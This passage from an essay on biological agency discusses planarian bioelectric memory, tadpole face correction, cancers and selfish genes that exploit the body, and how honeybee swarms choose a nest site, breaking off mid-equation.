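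## Growing and regenerating bodies: goals that no cell holds

An axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a leg amputated at any point along its length. Cells at the stump multiply and rearrange until the leg has all its structures, and then they stop. The leg is far larger than any of these cells, so it isn't obvious how they could detect that it is complete.

Experiments on flatworms have changed which body the cells build without changing their genes. This counts against the usual view that every cell stores the body's target form in its genes.

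### A worm that keeps growing two heads

Even a thin slice of a planarian flatworm can regrow the whole body. Planarian cells, like all living cells, keep a small voltage across their outer membrane. A cell is depolarised if its inside is relatively positive and hyperpolarised if it is relatively negative. Neighbouring cells share their voltages through gap junctions, channels that let charged particles pass between them. In an ordinary planarian, the head is more depolarised than the tail.

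In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues disturbed this pattern in genetically identical worms. They cut off the head and the tail, and within half an hour put the middle piece into octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Octanol breaks the body's electrical network into smaller patches, each with its own voltage, but does not set any cell to a particular voltage. The team renewed the solution daily for three days, moved the pieces to spring water and counted heads on day 21. Of almost 600 pieces, 25 per cent had grown a head at each end, 72 per cent had a head and a tail as usual, and the rest had odd shapes without eyes.

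The team then removed both heads from 100 of the two-headed worms and left the middle pieces in plain water. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, so none was left by then. All 100 pieces grew two heads again. Further cuts over several months had the same result, until the worms were too small to cut.

The octanol had also affected the normal-looking worms, though most experimenters would assume it had not. When the team cut these worms in plain water too, 23 per cent of 155 pieces grew two heads, which untreated pieces of that size never do. The worms that came out normal again kept producing two-headed ones in about the same proportion when they were cut. If each cut carries a one-in-four chance of two heads and two-headed worms never revert, only about 24 per cent of such pieces would still have a single head after five cuts. Two pieces of the same worm could also turn out differently,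 so the outcome was not fixed in the parent worm before the cut.

The normal-looking worms must have differed from untreated ones in some way. The team checked their tails for head tissue, an early head gene, a missing tail gene and an unusual distribution of dividing cells, and found none of these. But a dye that makes voltage visible revealed a second depolarised region at the tail end of worms that later grew a second head. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in 40 comparisons.

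The depolarised region might still have been a by-product of the change, so the team altered the voltage directly. They cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that hyperpolarises planarian tissue. Of these, 34 per cent grew back with one head, and they and their descendants stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms in a control solution stayed two-headed. Among the normal-looking worms, the drug lowered the share that grew a second head to 1 per cent. These results fit the findings in *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* that depolarising previously untreated worms during regeneration can produce two heads and hyperpolarising them can produce none.

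Voltage can even override gene activity that has already begun. The team gave octanol to pieces that had been regrowing for two days and whose rear ends had already switched on a tail gene. Three days later, the gene's activity had vanished in three worms out of ten and weakened in three others. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol made a different planarian grow heads shaped like those of other flatworm species, again without changing its genome.

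### What the worm stores

Durant and colleagues conclude that the voltage pattern stores the form the worm will regenerate into. One-headed and two-headed worms have the same genes, so genes alone can't explain the difference. The genes build the channels and pumps that make both patterns possible, much as the parts of a light switch allow it to rest up or down. The dye showed only the outermost twentieth of a millimetre, so it is unknown which cells hold the pattern.

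The results fit the idea that no cell holds the goal, but it is less clear that the whole worm holds it. Suppose cells at a wound build a head if their end is depolarised and a tail otherwise. Each cell would then need to register only nearby conditions. "Two heads" would be our description of what happens at both ends, and nothing in the worm would have to represent it.

The normal-looking worms are also hard to explain with a stored goal. If their goal is to have two heads, they fail to reach it three times out of four. In the researchers' own, simpler model, a signal running from head to tail normally keeps regeneration on course, and when octanol disrupts that signal, the outcome becomes a matter of chance. On this model, a normal-looking worm has lost a stabilising influence rather than gained a new plan. The two-headed worms, by contrast, rebuild the same body every time.

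Keeping a new form does not show that a worm has formed a long-range goal, even when evolution did not supply that form as a target, as with the two-headed body. A river diverted by a landslide also keeps to its new bed without having chosen it. A worm would come closer to setting a goal if it adopted a new form in response to a problem that the form solved.

### Tadpoles that correct their faces

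Reaching the same form from different starting points is better evidence of a goal than keeping an unusual form. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Michael Levin, the biologist whose laboratory carried out the two-head experiments, describes tadpoles that experimenters produced with facial organs in the wrong places. The eyes, jaws and other structures moved along unusual paths and stopped when they had formed a largely normal frog face.

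*Counting with Cilia* describes development as a process that reduces error, like a thermostat, which responds to the gap between the actual and the set temperature. If genes specified a fixed series of movements instead, an eye that started in the wrong place would make the usual movement and end up in another wrong place.

A second laboratory, also at Tufts University, measured how well tadpoles correct facial defects. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) deformed the faces of frog embryos in four ways. They examined the cartilage at stage 45, when tadpoles begin to feed, and again at stage 49, well before metamorphosis.

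| Treatment | Measure | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thioridazine, which blocks dopamine receptors | Severe defects | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe defects | 24% | 12% |
| A molecule that hinders cartilage formation | Any noticeable defect | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551, which acts on adrenaline receptors | Severe defects | 90–98% | 90–98% |

The tadpoles treated with thioridazine improved most. Their nostrils went from more than 10 degrees out of position at stage 45 to less than 3 degrees at stage 49, and the corners of their mouths became indistinguishable from those of untreated tadpoles. But some defects remained in the groups that improved, and one tadpole corrected only one eye. In the fourth group, much of the cartilage was missing and the tadpoles did not form it later, so tadpoles can apparently reshape existing structures but not create missing ones.

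Correction can also fail for reasons other than missing material. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms. At stage 45 one of the main cartilages of the face was about equally misshapen in both groups. By stage 49 its angle had returned to normal in the thioridazine group but worsened in the ivermectin group. A process that reduced every error should have corrected both. Ivermectin may have damaged the tadpoles' ability to correct the defect, and the researchers found that the facial nerves of the two groups differed markedly. They also note that nobody yet knows how a tadpole detects that its face is wrong. The claim that tadpoles compare their faces with a target is therefore still an inference from the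 outcome.

A body can also reach the same form by different means. The kidney tubules of a newt normally have eight to ten cells around their circumference. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe newts with extra copies of the genome, which make each cell larger. Fewer cells then form a tubule of the usual size, and when the cells are largest, a single cell bends around itself, leaving a channel in the middle. An instruction to put eight cells in a ring could not produce that result. The process seems to control the tubule's width, which is a property of the tubule as a whole.

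### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares such goals by how far they extend in space and time. He calls this extent the system's *cognitive light cone*, and it reaches as far as the most distant events that the system can measure and tries to regulate. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains the events that can influence it or that it can influence. On Levin's diagram, one axis shows distance from the system, and the other runs from the past it remembers to the future it anticipates.

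| System | Example of a goal | Extent in space | Extent in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single cell | A healthy internal chemistry | Micrometres | Minutes |
| Tissue of a limb | A complete limb | A whole organ | Until the limb is complete, with upkeep for years |
| Dog | Food or safety | Its surroundings, but not the next town | A long memory, but less than two weeks ahead |
| Human being | Stable world food prices | The whole planet | Beyond a lifetime |

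These are illustrations, not measurements. Pezzulo and Levin put a cell's scale at micrometres and minutes in one place, but elsewhere say that simple organisms such as cells influence things over a few millimetres and milliseconds. The spatial and temporal dimensions also don't have to grow together. A honeybee navigates over long distances but may not look far ahead in time, so no single number can describe the size of its cone.

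The wholes in the table also do not always include the goals of their parts. An axolotl's limb tissue works towards a leg with the right bones, but nothing suggests that the axolotl's brain contains a plan of those bones. Similarly, a surgeon who lost a finger could not tell the stump how to grow another. Levin allows for this because he holds that one body can contain several agents with different cones. The tissue and the animal can therefore each fail to understand the other's plans.

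Pezzulo and Levin write that the goal of building a limb seems "grandiose and incomprehensible to the cells". If anything outside a system's cone is inaccessible to its mind, as Levin holds, then a part with a small cone could never understand a whole with a much larger one. But the definition of the cone combines what a system can represent with what it tries to regulate, and people often represent things they don't try to regulate. Historians, for example, understand the aims of Roman emperors, whom they cannot influence. So a person with a small cone may still be able to understand a larger whole, while a cell may not, because it has no known way of representing things it doesn't try to regulate.

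### When a whole is more of an agent than its parts

A large goal is not enough to make a system a capable agent. Watson judges agency by whether a system can give up a short-term gain for a larger one later, and applies this test to the relation between a whole and its parts. Parts are in *frustration* with one another when one part getting what suits it prevents another from doing the same. A whole is more of an agent than its parts if it can resolve such frustrations by going through a worse state to reach a better one, when the parts alone would stay where they are.

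Suppose a group has three cells, each of type X or type Y. One is an X and can't change. The other two are both Y and can. A match between these two is worth 3 points, and a match between either of them and the fixed cell is worth 2. The group misses 4 points because neither Y matches the fixed cell. If one of them switched to X, it would gain 2 points and lose 3, so neither switches. Yet if one did, the group would miss 5 points instead of 4, and the second cell would then gain 5 by switching too, leaving the group with no missed points.

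Now suppose that links between cells can strengthen only while the tissue is young, and that each match in that period strengthens the link between the two matching cells. Suppose also that the two changeable cells took turns at being an X in that period, so each matched the fixed cell for a time but they never matched each other. Each link to the fixed cell now counts for 4 instead of 2, while the link between the two changeable cells still counts for 3. The first cell switches, because it gains 4 and loses 3, and the second follows. By the original values, the first switch is a temporary loss for the group, though no cell planned it. The knowledge that made this possible is in the strengths of the links, which Watson requires for the competence to belong to the whole.

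It is not clear that the tadpoles pass this test. *Bioelectric networks* describes displaced facial organs as getting past obstacles that would stop a less competent navigator. But Pinet and colleagues found that the average error in eye shape shrank continuously between the two stages in all three groups they measured, just as a ball rolling downhill gets steadily closer to the bottom. An eye that had to move further out of place before it could reach the right place would be evidence of delayed gratification.

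A related idea, *causal emergence*, is the extent to which the state of a whole carries information about its future that its parts, taken one at a time, do not. Imagine two genes, each of which is on or off with equal probability. If they match now, they will match at the next step, but a coin toss decides whether both are on or both off. If they differ now, they will differ at the next step, and a coin toss decides which of them is on. Someone who sees only one gene learns nothing about the next step, but someone who sees both learns whether the genes will match, which is one bit of information that neither gene carries alone.

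In simulations by Levin's group, training gene networks by association raised their causal emergence. This fits Watson's idea that experience can move competence into the relations among the parts. But causal emergence measures how a system's future depends on its present, not whether the system has a goal. The two genes in the example have causal emergence but no goal. A part of a system with causal emergence can also carry information about the whole. For example, a third gene that switched on whenever the other two matched would register the bit that neither of them carries.

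### Direction from a larger structure

The same experiments can be read differently under field theory, Babcock and McShea's view that larger structures direct the things inside them. One of their examples is the dung beetle, which walks in a straight line away from a dung pile so that other beetles can't steal its ball. Obstacles push it aside, but it returns to its course, guided by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. In experiments, beetles wearing small shields that hid the sky could not find their way. The beetle needs its eyes and brain, but the information about direction is outside it.

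According to Babcock and McShea, chemical gradients much larger than a cell steer its movements in an embryo and correct it when it strays. Genes produce the chemicals in bulk but cannot guide the cell, because they are inside it and carry no information at the scale of the embryo. The gradients don't need to want anything to direct the cell. Babcock and McShea even count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom.

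On this reading, the flatworm's voltage pattern is the larger structure, and it directs the cells. The worm would still be an agent to some degree, because it contains both the pattern and the cells. But the cells would lack information, which is different from lacking the ability to use it. A cell could follow the voltage around it without representing the body, just as a beetle can steer by polarised light without learning anything about the sun.

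Flatworm cells make the voltage pattern through their own pumps, channels and gap junctions, whereas beetles don't make sunlight, which weakens the comparison. Field theory holds that direction always passes from the larger structure down to the smaller one. But when octanol cut the links between the cells, the effect passed first from the cells up to the pattern and then back down to what the cells built, so it is easier to describe as a loop than as direction from above.

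### Whether "goal" adds anything

Someone could accept all these results and object that "goal" is only another name for a physical mechanism. They could point to a computer model by Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) that accounts for the arrangement of heads and tails after a wide range of treatments. Tests of the model showed that the nervous system helps determine which end of a regenerating worm becomes the head and which the tail. *Looking for keys in model organisms* (2026), by the philosopher Wiktor Rorot, discusses experiments in which an attached head could suppress the growth of a second one by sending signals along the nerve cords. If signals and voltages determine where the heads grow, it is hard to see what a goal would add to the explanation.

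Levin would answer that a metaphor is worth keeping if it helps experimenters predict and control things that other metaphors do not. The flatworm gives "goal" only modest support by that standard. The idea of a stored target led the team to try resetting it with a hyperpolarising drug, which worked in a third of the worms. But someone who knew only that depolarised ends become heads would have had reason to try the same experiment. The tadpoles and kidney tubules support the word better, because someone who thinks of a target form will expect a normal result from untried starting points, and a list of the usual movements gives no reason to expect that.

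The ivermectin tadpoles show the limits of that advantage. We can't predict which misshapen cartilages will recover and which will get worse just by knowing the target. We also need to know the underlying mechanisms. DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar argument about wound healing in the wider dispute over biological agency.

Rorot raises a problem for the shared-mechanism reply. Researchers identify agents at different scales partly by experiment and partly by stipulation, and they often borrow their interpretation from the brain. If they call a voltage pattern in the skin a memory because voltages in nerve cells serve memory, it would be circular to then use the pattern as evidence about how memory works in brains. Some experimental results avoid this problem because they don't depend on the comparison. For example, a brief treatment altered what a flatworm grew months later, and another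 treatment reversed the change. This is memory in the limited sense of a lasting trace that guides later behaviour, regardless of how memory works in brains. It gives the shared-mechanism reply another example, but no reason to think that tissue regenerating a head resembles a person making a plan.

### Whether belonging to a body makes cells simpler

McShea has also counted the kinds of parts inside cells, and found that cells in multicellular bodies have fewer kinds than free-living cells do. This is probably because the body takes over some of the work that a free-living cell has to do for itself, such as finding food and getting away from danger. A liver cell, for example, gets its food from the blood. Mature red blood cells in mammals are an extreme case, since they have lost even their nucleus.

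This complicates the argument from cells, which treats their lack of certain abilities as a fact about cells in general. If cells lost abilities because they became parts, their ignorance of the whole might partly result from belonging to it, and people who became parts of something larger could lose abilities too. Levin takes nearly the opposite view, that cells kept their flexibility and computational powers when they joined together and used them for larger goals. The two views are partly compatible, because the number of kinds of parts in a cell is an imperfect guide to what it can do, and a cell with fewer kinds may have become more specialized.

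A free-living cell such as an amoeba has never been part of a body, yet it gives no more sign of setting distant goals than a liver cell does. Belonging to a body therefore can't be the main reason cells lack that ability, although it may have led them to lose simpler ones, such as finding their own food. People have lived in states for only a few thousand years, which is little time for evolution to have removed any of their abilities. If belonging to a state or a firm does make people less able to understand it, the cause is more likely to be a narrow job or narrow training, and a person can change either within a lifetime.

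## Cancers and selfish genes: whether parts can use the whole

After a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, and muscle and fat cells take up sugar from the blood because they have receptors for insulin. They do not need to understand what the sugar is for. A body directs its cells almost entirely through signals to which they already respond. Cells have more limited influence over the person. Cells that run short of fuel can help make a person hungry, but they cannot persuade the person to end a fast by offering a reason.

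This much fits the claim that a whole can use the mechanisms of its parts but not the reverse. But a part can use a whole without giving it reasons. It only has to get the whole to serve the part's ends, which for a cancer cell or a gene can only mean making more copies of itself. Biologists know of many parts that do this at the expense of the body.

### Tumours that recruit blood vessels and nerves

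A tumour more than a millimetre or two across needs a blood supply. Its oxygen-starved cells release the same growth factor that healthy tissue releases when it needs more blood, and nearby vessels sprout towards them.

Tumours recruit nerves in a similar way. According to *The neuro-immune axis in cancer*, cancer cells secrete nerve growth factor and related proteins, along with molecules that guide growing nerve fibres. *Peripheral Nerves in Cancer* describes an experiment in which Ayala and colleagues grew prostate cancer cells in a dish with a cluster of sensory nerve cells. The nerve fibres grew towards the cancer cells, and once they touched, the cancer cells moved along the fibres towards the cluster. *Neural Innervation of Tumors* cites work showing that nerves promote the progression of prostate cancer, although pathologists had long taken nerves in tumours for a side effect of the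 disturbed tissue.

Mouth cancers with a mutation in the gene TP53 even turn sensory nerves into nerves that release adrenaline-like signals. *Cancer Neuroscience* reports that cutting out the sensory nerves prevented the change in mice.

Nearly every cell in the body carries the genes for these signals, because the body uses them in growth and repair, so a cancer cell only has to switch them on. No single cell contains the whole process by which nerves grow, but a cell can start that process, just as one person can empty an office building by setting off the fire alarm.

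### A tumour that has outlived its dog

The canine transmissible venereal tumour grows mainly on the genitals of dogs and spreads when living cancer cells pass from one dog to another during mating. *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues, 2019) compared 546 of these tumours from 43 countries. All of them descend from the cells of one dog that lived 4,000 to 8,500 years ago, probably in Asia. The tumour has spread around the world within the last 500 years, probably with dogs that travelled on ships.

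No cell can find a mate on its own, so the tumour relies on the dog's senses, legs and hormones to reach its next host. It does not seem to alter the dog's behaviour, and the dogs would mate without it, so it has less control over its host than a tumour that makes nerves grow. But it can use the dog without changing what the dog does, just as a passenger can use an airline without changing the route.

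At least five times, the tumour has also replaced its mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy) with those of host dogs, according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* (Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 2,000 years ago one branch of the tumour took up a piece of host DNA 15 million letters long, made of 11 fragments from six chromosomes. A tumour cell may have acquired this DNA by swallowing the remains of a dying cell.

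### Genes that get into more than half of the sperm

A mouse has two copies of each ordinary chromosome and passes one of them to each offspring, normally with an equal chance for either copy. A segregation distorter is a gene, or a group of linked genes, that raises its own chance of being passed on above one half. Biologists call such genes selfish, although genes have no motives.

The best-known example in mammals is the t haplotype, a large block of linked genes on mouse chromosome 17. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* explains that the block acts as both a poison and an antidote. Sperm without it swim vigorously but make no progress, so the male can pass the block on to as many as 99 per cent of his offspring. Females pass it on to half of theirs. In most variants, embryos with two copies die.

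The effect on a population is easy to calculate. Suppose that the population is large, that mice mate at random and each female mates once, and that males with one copy pass it on 90 per cent of the time. Let H be the share of adults with one copy. Then H/2 of the eggs and 0.9H of the sperm carry the t haplotype. An embryo gets two copies with probability 0.45H² and dies, and it gets exactly one with probability 1.4H − 0.9H². Among the survivors, the share with one copy is

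H′ = (1.4H − 0.9H²) / (1 − 0.45H²)

If 10 per cent of adults have one copy of the t haplotype, 13.2 per cent of adults in the next generation will have one copy. The table shows the haplotype's share of all copies of chromosome 17 from the first generation onwards, for three different reductions in fitness.

| Generation | No cost | Two copies are lethal | Two copies are lethal, and one copy cuts survival by 30% |
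| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 70.1% | 27.1% | 3.4% |

If the t haplotype did no harm, it would eventually replace every other version of the chromosome. If its only harm is to kill mice with two copies, it levels off at a third of all copies of the chromosome, at which point two thirds of adults carry it and a fifth of all embryos die. While the t haplotype is rare, the number of carriers would otherwise grow by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so harm to mice with a single copy stops the spread only if it reduces their survival by more than 29 per cent.

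In wild mice its share is usually only 5 to 15 per cent. In *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) followed a free-living population in a barn near Zurich and tested 2,177 pups over five and a half years. The share fell from 24 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, even though females with one copy lived longer than those without.

The researchers suspect that the cause is females mating with several males. The t haplotype disables much of a male carrier's sperm, which helps it against his other chromosome but puts him at a disadvantage against other males. In their model, however, the lower sperm count alone reduces the proportion of carriers by only about 20 per cent, even if every female mates twice. The remaining sperm must also be of poorer quality, but there is little direct evidence for that. In four laboratory litters with two fathers,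 the male with the t haplotype fathered 19 per cent of the pups.

Fruit flies have a distorter that kills rival sperm carrying many copies of a stretch of DNA called *Responder*. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, deleted the main driver gene from one version of the distorter, and the share of offspring that inherited its chromosome fell from nearly all to 54 per cent. Making flies produce extra RNA from *Responder* weakened that version but not another, so the two apparently kill sperm by partly different means. Selection acting separately on each version is enough to explain this. Reaching the same result by different means can be a sign of a goal, as with the newt's kidney tubules, but neither version is known to switch to a different method when something blocks its usual one.

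### Mitochondria that stop plants making pollen

Mitochondria have their own genes, and most flowering plants pass them on through seeds but not through pollen. A mitochondrial gene that prevents pollen from forming therefore loses no copies by doing so. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* explains that such a gene gains copies if the plant puts the saved energy into seeds.

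A mitochondrial gene that stops pollen can spread even if the gain in seeds is small. If plants without pollen make 10 per cent more seeds, the gene leaves 10 per cent more copies. A nuclear gene with the same effect would leave fewer copies, because nuclear genes normally pass through pollen as well as seeds, and the plant would need to make roughly twice as many seeds to compensate. This is why, as *The evolution and maintenance of trioecy with cytoplasmic male sterility* recounts, the theorist Lewis found that male sterility spreads more easily when the gene for it is mitochondrial.

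In one type of rice, the mitochondrial gene makes a protein that builds up in the tapetum, the tissue that feeds the developing pollen. The tapetum normally breaks down on a precise schedule. *Pentatricopeptide repeat proteins in crops* describes how the protein makes it break down too early, which leaves the pollen sterile. The plant already has a mechanism for destroying this tissue, and the mitochondria trigger it at a time that helps their own genes spread.

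Nuclear genes that restore pollen can spread in response. One of them reduces RNA from the rice gene to about a fifth of its normal level. Takatsuka, Iwai and colleagues (2025), in *A Pentatricopeptide Repeat Protein Restores Fertility in Tadukan‐Type Cytoplasmic Male Sterile Rice*, identified another restorer, which cuts up the mitochondrial gene's RNA in a different type of rice. The conflict is common, with mitochondrial male sterility found in more than 150 plant species, according to *Characterization and Transcriptome Analysis Reveal Abnormal Pollen Germination*.

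### Whether it counts as use

A defender of the one-way claim can point out that none of these parts represents anything about the whole. Selection preserved whichever variants left more copies. The t haplotype, for example, disables rival sperm even when the male mates with a female who also carries it, although 45 per cent of their embryos will then die. A part that understood mouse reproduction and aimed to spread itself might leave more copies by sparing rival sperm in such matings.

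The description is right, though selection doesn't seem to have kept improving the dog tumour. Baez-Ortega and colleagues found several early mutations that may have helped it grow, but little sign that later ones did. Most later mutations seem to have spread by chance, and the tumour may even be getting weaker. Whatever allows it to exploit mating was probably in place early on.

But the reply does not rescue the claim, because using something doesn't require a model of it. If a tumour couldn't use the body for lack of a model, bodies would hardly use their cells either. Selection shaped both insulin and its receptors, so insulin controlled the uptake of sugar for hundreds of millions of years before anyone knew it existed. People can use their cells knowingly, as when they get vaccinated, but that is a recent and small part of what bodies do with cells.

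Redefining "use" to mean "use with understanding" also makes the one-way argument circular, because its premise about use would then contain its conclusion about understanding. That leaves only the starting observation about cells, which does not show that every part must fail in the same way. For example, an official who exploits an institution may know very well how it works.

### How bodies suppress such parts

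Parts would exploit the whole far more often if bodies did nothing to stop them. Most animals begin as a single cell, the fertilised egg, so all their cells start with the same genes, and a gene gains little when one cell outcompetes another. This single-cell bottleneck also exposes harmful mutations. A mutation that makes cells multiply at the body's expense may spread while only some cells have it, but if it gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring will have it, and the offspring will probably die.

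Many animals also set aside, early in development, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. This separate germ line keeps a mutation in a skin cell from reaching the next generation, however fast the cell multiplies, and an ordinary tumour dies with its host.

The dog tumour gets around both barriers by moving directly between bodies as a group of cells, without passing through an egg. It then has to evade the new host's immune system. *Comprehensive Insight into the Male Dog Reproductive System in Health and Diseases* reports that growing tumour cells reduce the surface molecules that immune cells use to recognise foreign or abnormal cells. This protection is usually temporary. According to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, the tumour typically grows for a time and then stalls or shrinks, and it seldom spreads through the body or kills a dog unless the dog is a puppy or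 has a weakened immune system. Cancers that spread between animals rarely arise, and Baez-Ortega and colleagues counted only eight known cases in nature.

These defences work less well against segregation distorters, which are already in the germ line and act just before the bottleneck, when sperm compete to reach an egg. But other genes in the same animal can suppress them. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* describes how the harm distorters do favours genes that block them, which in turn favours distorters that get around the block. Few wild mice seem to have genes that block the t haplotype directly, and Manser and colleagues suggest that multiple mating may have made such genes unnecessary. If so, mating behaviour, a trait of the whole mouse, helps the mouse's other genes against the t haplotype, even though the t haplotype also depends on mating to spread.

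A body's control over its parts is therefore partly a product of evolution, and it can fail. Being part of a whole doesn't by itself mean being controlled by it.

### Bennett's Law of the Stack

A body depends on the flexibility of its parts, so it cannot simply restrict them as tightly as possible. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) describes this dependence with a theorem he calls the Law of the Stack. It treats a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and the organism, in which each layer's behaviour makes up the layer above.

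Each layer has a finite *vocabulary*, the set of conditions it can meet. A *policy* commits the layer to some of these conditions. A *completion* of the policy is any set of compatible conditions that includes everything the policy requires. The number of completions is the policy's *weakness*, which measures freedom because a weaker policy leaves more options open.

A hypothetical cell can secrete a hormone, contract and divide, in any combination. A policy that requires only secretion has four completions, because the cell can add contraction, division, both or neither. A policy that requires secretion and contraction has two.

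In Bennett's model, the completions of the lower layer's policy supply the vocabulary of the layer above. With four items in its vocabulary, the upper layer can form at most 2⁴ or 16 combinations, because each item is either in or out. With two items, it can form at most four. Bennett measures the upper layer's adaptability by its *utility*, U. To find U, take the weakest policy that does the upper layer's task correctly, count its completions, and subtract the number of correct outputs, C. If W is the weakness of the policy one layer down, then

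U + C ≤ 2ᵂ

The proof is by counting. The upper layer's weakest correct policy has U + C completions. Each completion is a combination that the upper layer can form, and the upper layer can form at most 2ᵂ combinations.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the upper layer has no vocabulary except what the lower layer's policy supplies. It also counts options regardless of their quality. Bennett concludes that a more adaptable upper layer requires a weaker policy below, but this follows only if the upper layer has already reached its limit. A policy with 20 completions allows more than a million combinations, so an upper layer that used a thousand of them could become far more adaptable without any change below. The theorem therefore explains why a layer with almost no freedom restricts everything above it, but it implies little about a body whose cells have many options.

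Bennett also uses the model to describe something like cancer. Suppose cell A can follow policy 1 or 2, cell B can follow 2 or 3, and cell C can follow 2 or 4. All three can cooperate on policy 2. If new restrictions rule out policy 2 for cell A, the three no longer have a policy in common, although B and C still do. Bennett uses the term "splinter" for a group that can still share a policy, and argues that controlling the parts too tightly can break up the whole.

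He presents this as an analogy, based on the view that cancer cells have become cut off from the signals that coordinate the body. The analogy fits tumours that recruit nerves rather badly, since they send and receive many of those signals. It fits the t haplotype no better. In the calculation, it spreads when nothing restrains it and declines when it harms its carriers enough.

The law bears on the one-way claim because it limits what a whole can do with its parts. The whole can use only the options that the parts' policies leave open. The law does not limit what the parts can do with the whole, nor does it cover what they could know about it. It also suggests why bodies remain open to exploitation. Cells need to be able to trigger blood vessel growth to heal wounds, and a tumour can use the same ability to feed itself.

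## Ant colonies and bee swarms: choices made without a leader

In "Ant Fugue", a dialogue in Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, an anteater talks about his friend Aunt Hillary, who is an ant colony. He converses with her by drawing trails in the ground and reading the trails that the ants lay in response, though the ants understand none of the conversation. A Daily Kos series on the book describes Aunt Hillary as a conscious colony whose levels of thought the characters discuss.

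Hofstadter assumes in the story that ants can do for a colony roughly what neurons do for a person, though he gives little detail about how. He also assumes that the colony can represent things that no ant represents, such as the Anteater's side of the conversation. The Anteater can notice this because he is outside the colony and looks at the trails as a whole.

Ant colonies and bee swarms choose where to live, and no member directs the choice, not even the queen. Their members are much better equipped than cells, since each ant or bee has its own senses and memory and can find its way home.

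### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and settle in a cluster nearby. They have filled up on honey and will not forage again until they have a home, so they can't search for long. The choice usually takes a few days:

1. Several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for cavities, typically in trees. According to Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, a scout judges a cavity by its volume, the size of its entrance and its height above the ground.
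2. Back at the cluster, the scout performs a waggle dance that shows where the site is. Live Science's *Head Butts & Waggle Dances* explains that she adjusts the length of the dance to the quality of the site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too.
3. Scouts also interrupt dances. A scout butts her head against a dancer and gives a short beep, the stop signal. After enough of these the dancer stops, and soon she also stops visiting her site.
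4. When the scouts committed to one site reach a threshold number, or quorum, scouts begin to make a piping sound. This prompts the other bees to warm up for flight, and the swarm leaves for the site.

Biologists already knew the stop signal from foraging, where it reduces recruitment to dangerous food sources. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied what it does when a swarm is choosing a home. In close-up recordings of 40 dancing scouts, 23 received stop signals and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. In another 109 dances, the signals came mostly near the end. Long dances had not received many signals by the middle, as they would have if signals simply became more common as a dance went on.

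The team then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest sites and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. Given the numbers of marked scouts, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 trials.

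The imbalance disappeared once piping began. Dancers then received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts. Ending all the dances at this stage probably helps ensure that the scouts are with the swarm when it takes off. In two more swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals while the swarm was choosing, compared with 66 per cent in the swarms with two boxes. Scouts therefore seem to use the signal mainly against a rival site until the swarm has decided. Nobody knows how they recognise a dance for another site, though they may read the location from the dance or notice a different smell.

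### How stop signals break a tie

Two equally good sites could leave a swarm stuck, with half its scouts committed to each. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, give equations for any number of sites. For two equal sites, let a and b be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let u be the share committed to neither, so that a + b + u = 1. Then

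rate of change of a = γu − αa + ρau − βab

rate of change of b = γu − αb + ρbu − βab

The first term covers uncommitted scouts that discover the site for themselves, and the second covers committed scouts that lose interest. The third covers recruitment by dancing, which requires a committed scout to meet an uncommitted one. The last covers stop signals, which require scouts from rival sites to meet. A scout that receives these signals becomes uncommitted again.

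In a version that Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed, γ and ρ equal the value v of the site and α equals 1/v. Scouts therefore take up and advertise a good site faster and abandon it more slowly. For two sites of value 5, γ and ρ are 5 and α is 0.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

rate of change of (a − b) = (a − b) × (5u − 0.2)

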